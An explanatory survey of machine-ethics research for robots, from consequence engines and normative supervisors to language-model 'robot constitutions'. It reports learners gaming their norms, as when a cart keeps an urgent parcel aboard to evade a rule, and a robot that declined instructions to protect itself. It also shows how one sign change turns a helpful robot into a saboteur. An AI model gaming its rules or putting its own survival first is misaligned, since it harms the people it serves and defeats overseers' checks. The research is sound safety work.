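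The engine gave neither robot priority, so in the failed runs the ethical robot wavered between them and arrived too late for either. It succeeded in the other runs only because small accidental differences in where and when the robots started sometimes made the danger to one show up first. The engine also made a new choice every half second with no memory of the last, which probably made the ethical robot more likely to switch from one robot to the other.

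Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but did not because they thought it needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. That would be a good reason not to prefer, say, the younger of two people, but it is a less convincing reason to have no rule at all. A robot that picked one at random and stuck to its choice would have given both an equal chance and presumably saved more of them.

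Some critics say that robots like the e-puck are not ethical but merely "safety plus". Winfield, Michael and colleagues reply with the example of a passer-by who stops a child from walking into a hole in the pavement. This keeps the child safe, but it is also a moral act because it expresses care for her. They accept that robots have no intentions and say that an ethical robot embodies the good intentions of its designers. This reply supports praising the designers, but it doesn't distinguish the robot from a guard rail, which also embodies good intentions. The better reason for calling the e-puck ethical is that, unlike a guard rail, it has a program that compares harm to the robot with harm to others.

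### Humanoid robots that follow Asimov's laws

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield applied the same idea to two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One represented a human, and the other had an "ethical layer" that simulated the robot's options about once a second. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), the layer followed Asimov's three laws. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the laws as a convenient test and did not claim that robots should obey them.

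The layer calculated how safe each robot would be from its predicted final distance *d*, in metres, to a dangerous spot:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The result is about 0.08 at the spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If an action would leave the "human" with a safety of 0.75 or less (within about 36 centimetres of the spot), the layer scored that action by the human's safety alone. Otherwise, it took account of the robot's own safety and any order the human had given.

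Four experiments tested the order of priority:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its default goal was the dangerous spot | Went to the safe spot instead |
| The human ordered it to the dangerous spot | Obeyed |
| The human walked towards the dangerous spot | Stepped in the way, close to the danger |
| The same, but the human had ordered it elsewhere | Stopped the human first, then obeyed |

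The robot behaved as Asimov's laws require, but the second result shows why few owners would want those laws. The robot would walk into danger if anyone told it to, even for no reason. The rescues were easier than rescuing real people would be, because the ethical robot could walk more than twice as fast as the one it had to save, and the layer modelled a "human" as always moving in a straight line.

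This design included a partial remedy for hesitation. The robot switched to a new action only if that action scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best one, so small fluctuations did not make it change course. Winfield's *Could we make a moral machine* includes a video clip in which a humanoid robot has to deal with two others in danger. He writes in the caption that "our indecisive robot can save them both", but a single clip cannot show how often it would succeed.

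### Making the same robot competitive or aggressive

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used the same kind of robots to show how easily someone could misuse an ethical design. They imagined a woman guessing which cup hides a ball in a shell game, with help from a robot that can see through the cups. In the laboratory, one robot played the woman and walked towards one of two buttons. The robot assistant knew which button was correct and could go to either one, point to either one or do nothing.

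The assistant predicted the result of each action and gave it a value for the woman, *q*ₕ, and a value for itself, *q*ₑ. One line of code determined how it used these values:

| Version | Value of an action | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₕ | Points to the correct button if she is heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q*ₑ | Goes to the correct button itself and ignores her |
| Aggressive | −*q*ₕ | Points to the wrong button if she is heading for the correct one |

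A robot needs the same knowledge of a person's goals to help her as to harm her, so a single minus sign is enough to make a helpful robot sabotage her instead. This aggressive robot gains nothing from her loss.

The experiment makes the sabotage look somewhat easier than it would be, because the robot that played the woman always followed the assistant's advice. A real player would probably stop trusting the assistant after losing a few times. But a subtler robot could give bad advice only occasionally, or only when the stakes were high. A patient who depends on a care robot may also have no way to check what it tells her.

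Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical safeguard in which the robot regularly connects to a secure server to authenticate its ethical rules and shuts down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined hacker or an unscrupulous manufacturer. A manufacturer could leave the check out. They conclude that engineering cannot prevent the misuse of ethical robots and that regulation and legislation must do so, with people bearing the responsibility. They are right about manufacturers, but the server might still be useful in a hospital, where it could catch a faulty update or clumsy tampering.

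### Three ethical theories and one drone

The consequence engine applies one kind of ethics. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, wrote formal models of three: utilitarian ethics, duty-based ethics and the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine, which comes from Catholic moral philosophy, allows an action with a harmful side effect if the action is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the harm, the harm is not the means to the good result, and the good result is important enough to justify the harm. Bonnemains and colleagues designed a thought experiment about a drone to show how the models' judgements differ.

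A hypothetical case shows how such differences arise. A driverless lorry whose brakes have failed is rolling towards five people. A drone could ram the lorry into a side street, where it would kill one person, or stop the lorry by knocking a bystander into its path, which would kill the bystander.

| Action | Utilitarian rule: minimise deaths | Duty: never cause a death | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
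| Do nothing | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ram the lorry into the side street | Right | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Knock the bystander into its path | Right | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The three rules each give a different verdict on ramming the lorry, because "right" here means that the drone must not stand by, while "permitted" means that it may. Double effect distinguishes between the two ways of killing one person because the bystander's death is the means of saving the five, while the death in the side street does nothing to save them. They would be just as safe if the street were empty.

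The three rules also require different information. The utilitarian rule requires only the number of deaths that follow from each action. The duty also requires the software to determine whether the drone caused those deaths. Double effect requires the software to represent the whole chain of causes and the drone's goals. A consequence engine that gives each outcome a danger score from 0 to 10 could supply the first kind of information but not the others.

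Formal models still require judgement. An earlier program applied double effect, and Bonnemains and colleagues criticise it for deciding whether a harm was proportionate only by counting the lives saved. They do not claim that their own approach is free of subjectivity, but say that formalisation makes the subjectivity easier to identify and locate. In the table, for example, someone had to decide that "never cause a death" was the relevant duty. A duty to rescue people would have led to different verdicts.

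Bonnemains and colleagues suggest that a machine which shares authority with a human operator could present the arguments for and against each option under several ethical theories, including some arguments the operator might not have thought of. This could help a hospital plan its rules in advance, but a drone operator with three seconds to decide would have no time to read the arguments.

*Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019) records a more basic objection from the roboticist Raja Chatila, that machines cannot make ethical decisions because ethical discernment is not merely a computational process. The drone case partly supports him, because a program can fill in every cell of the table but can select which column to follow only if someone has given it a rule for that too.

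### What model checking can prove

*Model checking* can show, within limits, what a robot would do beyond the thirty-three trials, because it automatically searches every state that a model of the system can reach. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to a consequence engine by rewriting the engine in a form that a model checker called AJPF could analyse. AJPF runs the actual program through all its possible executions, so nobody has to write a separate description of the program that might contain mistakes.

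The program for this version first keeps only the actions with the lowest total danger to humans, then chooses from these the one least dangerous to the robot. An advantage for the robot can therefore never outweigh a greater total danger to humans.

A robot can be in infinitely many positions in the physical arena, but a model checker needs a finite number, so Dennis and colleagues represented the arena as a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

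AJPF proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because they sometimes did when the hole lay between the robot and a human and the robot could not get there in time. Dennis and colleagues then proved a more limited property for each human: if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

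Winfield and colleagues had not necessarily expected this to hold for both humans, since a robot that can reach either of two people may still be unable to save both. It held because the program always moved the robot first to the same far corner, the closest safe point to its goal. From there, whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked its way to human 2. Calculating probabilities with a second tool showed that human 1 never fell in and that human 2 sometimes did. The method for choosing the shortest route therefore gave human 1 priority without anyone having decided that it should, although they had wanted to leave that question to ethicists.

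The proof concerns what the robot believes, and in this kind of program a belief is a statement that the agent has stored, whether or not it is true. If a dirty camera fails to detect a person beside the hole, the robot does not believe that anyone is in danger. The person can then fall in without making the proved statement false, because the statement applies only when the robot believes someone is in danger. The proof therefore covers what the program does with the information from its sensors, but not whether that information is correct. It also does not show that real people move like those on the grid, who step towards the hole or stay where they are.

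The proof is still useful because, if someone fell into the hole, investigators would have good reason to look first at the sensors, the motors or the assumptions about how people move. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) considers the harder case of a machine that must sometimes decide whether to obey a rule.

But engineers must also know what to prove. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They do not think asking stakeholders for their values is enough to guarantee that a system is correct. For example, a model checker could prove that a car always spares the young, but the proof would not show that it should.

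### Speed, explanations and failures

The right design for a robot depends on how much time it has, what people will want to know afterwards and which kind of failure they can tolerate.

| Design | Speed | Explanation it can give | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor with prohibitions | Probably fast, since it checks one proposed action | The rule that blocked the action | Allows a harm that no rule covers, or blocks a necessary action |
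| Consequence engine | About 30 simple actions in half a second | The predicted result of each action | Predicts wrongly, or hesitates between equal options |
| Several theories | Slower if it has to trace causes | The verdict of each theory | The theories disagree |

The figure for the consequence engine makes it look better than it is, because the e-puck lacked the computing power to run the simulation and an external laptop ran it instead. Winfield and colleagues had also programmed the arena into the simulation, so the robot could not respond to changes in its surroundings. A hospital corridor contains far more objects than the arena did, and people there do not keep to a straight line.

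Arkin prefers explicit logic to neural networks partly because it allows the robot to explain its decisions. To support these explanations, the robot should record what its sensors detected and which actions it rejected. If the cart mistook a laundry trolley for a stretcher, "I stopped because of the stretcher rule" would not help an accident inquiry. Hutler and colleagues add that an explanation should mention the harm the robot was trying to avoid, in enough detail for a technician to correct the program.

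A hospital cart could combine the designs. A consequence engine could predict which actions would block the stretcher, and a governor could rule out any action that was forbidden regardless of its consequences, such as entering an operating theatre. The governor should come last so that it would also catch mistakes in the engine's scoring. It would need to leave at least one action permitted for emergencies, or it might forbid every option and the cart would stop where it was.

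Few of these designs have been used outside the laboratory. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 ethical machines in the research literature up to 2020, but they counted software as well as systems that existed only as detailed descriptions. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, writing at about the same time, knew of only five experimental demonstrations with ethical robots, including their own. In one of the others, a robot declined instructions if it calculated that following them would harm it. In another, a robot guarding a prisoner of war had to choose whether to respond to an attack with violence. All five demonstrations took place in constrained settings and used very limited ethics.

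Research on checking a robot's actions before it carries them out continued in 2026 with *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. In runtime enforcement, a separate component monitors a program as it runs and corrects any action that would break a rule, much as Arkin's governor does. If the robot keeps learning, this works only as long as the robot describes its intended actions in terms the component can recognise.

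## Robots that learn from experience and from people

Engineers wrote the rules for governors and consequence engines by hand. Many robots instead learn much of their behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, which uses trial and error to collect points. The designer sets the points, for example 10 for a delivery and −1 for every minute it takes. The robot tries different actions, usually in a simulator at first, and keeps estimating how many points each action will bring in each situation, both immediately and later. It increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimates. The choices it learns to make in each situation are its *policy*.

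Because nobody tells the robot how to earn the points, it may find methods that its designer would not have thought of, and some of them will be bad. A delivery cart that gets points only for speed will learn to cut in front of patients if that saves time.

### Why a penalty is weaker than a rule

Subtracting points for bad behaviour, the obvious remedy, deters it only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a shortcut through a waiting area gains the cart 3 points but carries a 0.1 probability of blocking a patient, for which the designer subtracts 20 points. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, so the cart comes out 1 point ahead on average and learns to take the shortcut.

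A penalty of more than 30 points would stop the cart from taking this shortcut. But if the shortcut blocked a patient only once in a hundred trips, the penalty would have to exceed 300, and designers rarely know such probabilities in advance. If they set the penalty very high to be safe, such as a million points for touching anyone, the cart may learn never to leave its charging bay.

Another approach is to limit the violations directly. With E for the average over many runs, the robot's task is then to

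maximise E[points] subject to E[violations] ≤ *d*

Suppose the cart makes 40 trips a week and the hospital sets *d* at one blocked patient a week. The cart may then take the shortcut on ten trips, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. Many learning programs solve such problems by automatically adjusting the penalty until violations fall to the limit. Here the penalty would settle at 30, where the shortcut's expected penalty equals its gain. This lets the hospital choose a number of blocked patients, which a nurse can understand, instead of a number of points.

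However, the limit applies only to the average. With ten shortcuts a week, the cart would still block three or more patients in about 7% of weeks. The limit also holds only if the probabilities in the simulator match those in the real waiting area, and the robot may exceed it many times while learning. Setting *d* to zero would rule out the shortcut, but also every other route with any risk, which in a busy hospital may be all of them.

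### Letting an algorithm set the penalties

Designers could also reward good behaviour instead of punishing bad. In 2019 Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed a "restraining bolt", named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, which gives the learner extra points whenever it satisfies a logical formula. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains why this can backfire. In logic, the rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians. A car could therefore collect points by lingering in an empty street, which the researchers call "procrastination". For this reason Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, instead only subtracted points for violations.

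They still had to find the right penalties by trial and error. A year later, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan introduced an algorithm to find them. It treats each norm as a separate goal and calculates how large the penalty must be to outweigh the points from the task. In the waiting-area example, it would choose a penalty above 30. They proved that if the norms do not conflict, a policy that is the best possible for every norm minimises violations, with later violations counting for less than earlier ones. If norms conflict, people rank them.

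AIhub describes a test in a simple strategy game. The agent had to stay out of dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, and the deadline took priority. It crossed one dangerous area because that was the only way out of its corner of the map. Later it could have collected more resources by crossing another, but it took the safe route. This is better than a badly chosen penalty would achieve, since a penalty low enough to allow the necessary crossing might also have allowed the one for extra resources.

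The guarantee holds only if the agent has learned the best possible behaviour, which is realistic in a small game but not in a hospital. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, therefore adapted the method to neural networks, which can handle far more situations. The exact calculation no longer works at that scale, so their program tries many combinations of penalties and keeps one that gives good results. They also warn that, under a strict ranking, if every useful action carries some risk of breaking the top norm, the agent may ignore all the lower norms and its task, like the cart that never leaves its charging bay. Their version lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. This is sensible, but somebody must again decide how large a gain on one norm justifies a given loss on another.

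### Shields and the normative supervisor

Engineers can remove a forbidden action from the robot's options instead of penalising it. A *shield* does this for unsafe actions. Before the robot starts work, software uses a formal description of safe behaviour to calculate which actions could lead to an unsafe state, and the shield then blocks them. The engineers must describe in advance how the surroundings can change. The logic that shields normally use is also poorly suited to duties that arise only after the robot has broken another duty, such as the duty to call the nurse when the medicine is late.

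Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a filter that can represent such duties, because it uses defeasible logic. At every step, it works as follows:

1. The learner reports its situation and the actions open to it.
2. The supervisor translates these into logical facts and works out which actions the norms forbid.
3. The learner's policy chooses the action with the most expected points from those that remain.
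4. If no action remains, the supervisor scores each option by the number of norms it would satisfy minus the number it would break, and offers the best. It also files a report on the violation.

The test was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander around. A ghost normally kills Pac-Man, but after eating a "power pellet" he can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers prohibited eating ghosts and called this version "vegan" Pac-Man. A "vegetarian" Pac-Man had to spare only the blue ghost. Since the learner has no action called "eat a ghost", the rules also had to define which actions count as eating one. For example, moving north counts if an edible ghost is within reach to the north.

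Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, ran 1,000 games under each set of rules. These are the results for a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 (none blue) |
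| Vegan, and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Vegan, and keep out of the whole area around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The supervisor stopped almost all the ghost-eating, with little effect on how many games Pac-Man won. Nearly all the remaining violations in the vegan games happened when he was caught between two edible ghosts and every move might lead to eating one. The supervisor could not prevent this because it checks only the next move, whereas a person would have steered away a few moves earlier.

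The last two rows show what can happen when a policy is not trained with the filter that restricts it. Pac-Man can win without power pellets, but his policy had learned to go for them and kept ranking the forbidden move first. When the filter blocked that move, the next in the ranking was sometimes to stand still, and he could stay there until a ghost killed him. In the last row, the forbidden area also contained food that he needed to win. A hospital cart with the same design might wait for hours outside a ward if it had learned to cross that ward before the hospital closed it to carts.

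The supervisor's success also depended on the learner's training. In an earlier set of 100 games, a vegetarian Pac-Man with less training ate a blue ghost. He and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the ghost became edible only after the supervisor had approved his move. With more training, he no longer got into that position. An inspector who checked only the rules would therefore not know how often the robot would break them.

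Checking the rules typically took about a thousandth of a second, and the longest check took about a tenth of a second. That would be fast enough for a cart, although a maze with two ghosts has far fewer facts to check than a hospital. Because the rules are separate from the learned policy, engineers can change them without training the robot again. They can also replace the reasoning software, as *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) did with the same games.

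### A principle from cases on which ethicists agree

People have to write the supervisor's rules, but the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had a program learn a rule from examples. Their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good* describes the robot they wanted, which would remind a patient to take her medicine and tell a doctor if she refused. Its duties are to prevent harm, do the patient good and respect her autonomy. Any of these duties can outweigh another, and the program had to learn when.

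It starts from cases in which people have already settled the right answer. The following cases are invented, but they show the principle:

| Refused medicine | Harm if the robot accepts the refusal | Benefit lost | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | None | Small | Accept |
| Strong painkiller | None | Large | Challenge |
| Heart pill | Some | Small | Challenge |

The program searches for a general rule that gives the right answer in every case. One simple rule that works here is to challenge the patient's decision if accepting it would lead to any harm or a large loss of benefit. The Andersons' program produced much the same principle from its own cases. The three cases in the table don't determine whether to challenge a patient who refuses a medicine with a moderate benefit, since a rule that did so would fit them equally well. Someone would have to ask the ethicists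 about a fourth case to settle this.

The Andersons put the principle into a Nao, the small humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield also used. A doctor tells the robot when a dose of medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do and how soon, and how much good taking it could do and how soon that benefit would be lost. As time passes, the robot recalculates how far each option satisfies or violates its duties. It reminds the patient when a reminder is the better option under the principle, and emails the doctor only when the patient could be harmed or lose a considerable benefit. The Andersons believed it was the first robot whose actions depended on an ethical principle.

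The Andersons later tested a more general version of the program, called GenEth. Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, answered 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas in several areas, including medication reminders. Their answers agreed with the program's principles in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. This is encouraging, but the panel was small and the questions came from the researchers. The other 17 answers differed even though the Andersons look for areas in which ethicists tend to agree.

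The Andersons think that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that this would also mean giving up the benefits of such machines, such as the prevention of accidents that driverless cars could offer. The objection is stronger for cars than for the Nao, which can leave a disputed case to the doctor.

A great advantage of the Andersons' method is that its result is a sentence people can read. A nurse can see from it, for instance, that a patient of sound mind who refuses her heart pill can't keep this private, because the robot will email the doctor. If the nurse thinks this is wrong, she can say so before the robot arrives on the ward. It is harder to notice how much the robot's behavior depends on the doctor's estimates. If a cautious doctor exaggerates the harm of a missed dose, the robot will remind patients too often.

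### Learning by watching and by being told

Ethicists cannot supply cases for every custom on every ward, so a robot may have to learn some customs from the people around it. In 2018 Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz published a method for learning how important different norms are from the way someone behaves. The program is given a list of norms and searches for the weights that best explain the behaviour. For example, if a porter normally walks slowly past patients but hurries when carrying blood for an operation, the program would give more weight to delivering blood on time than to walking slowly. Kasenberg and Scheutz demonstrated the method in a simple grid world.

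Neufeld and colleagues note that a related method by Kasenberg and Scheutz can handle conflicts between norms but does not address permissions or duties that arise from a violation. It also requires a model of how the surroundings respond to the agent's actions, which a robot new to a ward would not have.

Observers may also disagree about a norm or see only part of it. Vasanth Sarathy, Scheutz and Bertram Malle therefore proposed in 2017 that a robot should store a range of confidence with each norm and link the norm to a context, such as a library. If three visitors tell the robot that talking is forbidden there and one says it is fine, the range stays wide, and the robot has a reason to ask someone else. This seems better than settling on a yes or no from four opinions, though the robot must still decide whether to talk in the meantime.

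Robots learn faster from instruction than from observation. A nurse who says "don't go into room 12 while the door is shut" gives the robot a usable rule in a few seconds, and she knows what she has taught it. But the robot then needs another rule about whose instructions to follow, because otherwise a patient could tell it never to report a missed dose, or a child could tell it to block the lift.

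### Learning from the other's position

A robot could also learn to avoid harming others by estimating what would happen to it in their place. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried this with a simulated robot that shares a room with a cat. The robot earns a point for every step it keeps working, and in a collision either of them may come to harm, depending on their positions. From its own accidents, the robot learns how good or bad each position is for itself. It then swaps its place with the cat's in the simulation and uses the same estimates for the cat. The value of an action is a weighted average:

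value = *β* × (value for the robot) + (1 − *β*) × (value in the cat's place)

The number *β* sets how selfish the robot is. Suppose that pushing past the cat is worth 100 to the robot and 20 in the cat's place, while waiting is worth 90 to each. With *β* = 0.5, pushing past scores 60 and waiting scores 90, so the robot waits. With *β* = 0.9, pushing past scores 92 and waiting still scores 90, so the robot pushes past.

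The less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn how to survive. Survival was easier for the selfish robots because an injured cat left the room, which removed the only danger to them. An ordinary penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also reduced the harm. Empathy was therefore unnecessary in this game, because the designers knew about the cat and could penalize harming it. The method would be more useful for harms that nobody had thought to list.

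This method can teach a robot to avoid only harms that it could suffer itself. A heavy cart that is unharmed when it bumps into a toddler would not learn how the bump affects the toddler. Similarly, a machine without a sense of shame would not learn to knock before entering a bathroom. Bussmann and colleagues recognise that many rewards do not carry over from one kind of agent to another. They also gave their robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight, but a robot in a house could not rely on having that information.

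### Bad examples, loopholes and changes after delivery

People's behaviour is an unreliable guide for a robot because people sometimes do things they know they shouldn't. A car that learned from ordinary drivers would learn to speed. If the staff on a ward answered some patients' calls more slowly than others', a robot that watched them would probably copy the difference, even if no one intended it. Collecting more examples does not help when they all contain the same fault. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed searching the web for what people had considered acceptable, which would have given a robot a great many such examples.

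Good rules can also have loopholes that a learner will find. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this "norm avoidance", where the agent games its norms much as other learners game their points. Suppose a hospital exempts urgent deliveries from the rule about giving way to stretchers. A cart that gets points for speed might learn to keep one urgent parcel on board all day. It would never break the rule, so a supervisor that checked for violations would have nothing to report.

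In a milder example, one version of the rules barred Pac-Man from eating ghosts but let him eat as many as he liked once he had eaten one. He broke the rule in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 under the plain vegan rule. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points taught him to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. Their explanation is plausible, although most of the extra ghosts were ones he was allowed to eat, and the difference in violations is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest withholding the points for anything that results from a violation. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) goes further and has the supervisor assign punishments during training, so that the policy adapts to the norms from the start.

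A robot that keeps learning in the customer's house raises the problem again after testing ends. A family that praises its robot for speed may gradually teach it to rush past the baby. The manufacturer can prevent this by freezing the policy before sale, but then the robot will never learn that this family keeps a bucket on the stairs. A compromise is to let it learn routes and habits while a supervisor with fixed rules filters its actions. Even then, the meaning of the rules can change. If the software that recognises distress keeps learning, it may classify fewer and fewer people as "highly distressed" even though nobody has edited the rule.

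Costantini proposes that such an agent regularly check itself. The designer specifies conditions that must hold after certain events or within a certain time, and how often the agent must test them. If a condition fails, the agent takes a countermeasure, which may include replacing one of its own software components. It should also tell its users when it has developed a new goal. Her design could even let a robot refuse to do something its makers built in, if that conflicted with a rule it learned later. This would be welcome if the learned rule were better than the original, but the robot has no independent way to tell, and a family or a prankster may have taught it the rule. It would be safer to let learned rules add restrictions but never remove them.

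These problems are harder to detect when the norms are inside a neural network, which people can test but not read. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini suggested training such networks on existing cases to recognise acceptable decisions in similar ones. A robot can perform as well without a readable rule as with one. In 2019 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues trained a vegan Pac-Man without giving it a written rule, and it ate about 0.03 ghosts a game, roughly as few as with the supervisor. But only the supervisor could report which rule had applied when Pac-Man ate a ghost.

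Researchers have found partial remedies. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe one algorithm that checks whether a learned policy meets an obligation written in logic, and another that changes the policy if it does not. The check covers only the obligations people thought to specify. Alcaraz keeps the norms outside the network. Several programs, each representing a stakeholder such as the user or the manufacturer, present arguments about whether a norm applies in a given situation, and the learner trains under their supervision. Another algorithm extracts such arguments from data, so people do not have to write them all by hand.

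The hospital would also need to change the rules from time to time. With a separate supervisor, someone edits the list of rules. With penalties, engineers normally have to retrain the robot, although the 2025 method of Neufeld and colleagues lets them switch off a norm the agent has already learned by setting its penalty to zero, and switch it back on later. A norm that is new to the agent still requires more training, which is a serious drawback if the hospital discovers, with the cart already in use, that its rule about stretchers doesn't cover wheelchairs.

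## Written rules for robots run by large AI models

If the software that directs a hospital cart can read English, the hospital can extend the cart's rule about stretchers by adding the words "and wheelchairs". Nobody has to translate the rule into logic or retrain the cart. Roboticists gained this option only in the 2020s, when they began to let large language models choose what robots do.

### How language models came to direct robots

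A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text, including everyday facts such as that a cloth soaks up spilled milk. In 2022 researchers at Google used one to break a person's request into steps that a robot could carry out. Other researchers had language models write code to control robots. A *vision-language model* also accepts images, so it can describe what a robot's camera shows. A *vision-language-action model* turns images and words into motor commands.

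Many robots now combine these models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that talks with people, plans a task and checks its progress, while a second model moves the robot's limbs.

Written rules suit this arrangement because the planning model already takes its instructions as text. An engineer puts the rules in front of each request, and the model processes both together. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a roboticist's 2009 objection to Asimov's laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A set of behavioural rules written in ordinary language for the model that directs a robot is now called a *robot constitution*.

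### AutoRT's handwritten constitution

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried a constitution on a fleet of office robots. The robots' job was to collect training data by handling whatever they found, so they needed a way to choose suitable tasks. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe the steps:

1. The robot drives to a place with objects to handle.
2. A vision-language model describes the scene and names five objects, such as a sponge and a napkin.
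3. A language model reads the description and the constitution, then proposes tasks.
4. A language model checks each task against the constitution. It either rejects the task with a reason or assigns it to a human operator, a fixed program or a learned one.
5. The system picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.

The constitution had three main kinds of rule. Foundational rules adapted Asimov's laws. Safety rules discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. Embodiment rules described the limits of the robot's body, which had only one arm and could not lift heavy things.

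These rules governed which tasks the robots attempted, but not how their arms moved. A robot that had accepted "wipe the table" could still knock a mug onto someone's foot, so the robots also had ordinary safeguards. According to OODA Loop's *Google wrote a 'Robot Constitution'* (2024), they stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a threshold, and human operators could turn them off with a physical switch.

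Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four buildings. Ahn and colleagues examined 259 proposed tasks and judged 228 of them (88%) safe and feasible. The model's own check removed only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, along with 28 suitable ones. Of the 214 tasks left, 200 (93%) were acceptable, and human operators refused the other 14.

The researchers also set up five difficult scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without a constitution, 9 of the model's 50 proposals were acceptable. When the prompt for proposing tasks included the constitution, 35 of 50 were. When the checking prompt included it too, 30 tasks remained and 25 of them were acceptable. Ahn and colleagues concluded that giving a language model instructions does not guarantee that it will follow them, and that such robots need some human supervision.

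### Turning dangerous scenes into rules

People who write a constitution by hand will overlook some dangers. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, therefore had AI models invent dangerous situations and write rules to prevent them:

1. The researchers take a real image of a home or office.
2. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous change, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it.
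3. The vision-language model imagines several contexts for the new picture and writes desirable, undesirable and neutral instructions for each.
4. It also writes rules against the undesirable ones.

One resulting rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Context matters because picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

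The researchers made more questions from injury reports that about 100 American hospitals send to a national database. In one report, a 56-year-old woman cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs. A language model turned these reports into scenes with safe and unsafe actions. In one scene, a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway can put up "Wet Floor" signs or leave the floor unmarked. A third set of questions consists of ethical dilemmas, some of them from science fiction.

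The whole collection, called the ASIMOV benchmark, contains about 514,000 scenes and 2.9 million instructions. But people labelled only 1,140 of the instructions as desirable or undesirable, all of them in the small part that the researchers kept for evaluation.

The researchers could make a constitution by picking rules at random or by having a language model summarise thousands of them. The best method went through the rules one at a time and added only those that were new and did not conflict with the rules already included. This check is less reliable than the logical tools used for SLEEC rules, since a constitution of 128 rules has 8,128 pairs to compare and a language model may miss a conflict.

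The last step is automatic amendment. A language model generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, amends the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more problems or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot surgeon from making a cut that would save a patient's life, so the law is amended to require the robot to minimise harm instead. The York group's nurses and lawyers did much the same when they added exceptions to the rule about curtains. A language model works faster, but it can correct only the problems it identifies, and it might miss that a patient could be embarrassed.

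### What 84.3% agreement means

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The model labeled each instruction according to whether carrying it out would violate the constitution. The score is the percentage of these labels that matched the human labels, and guessing would score about 50%.

They tested each constitution in two modes. In the second, they told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. This helps to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the model's own training. The best-known results are averages of the two modes:

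| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules generated from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
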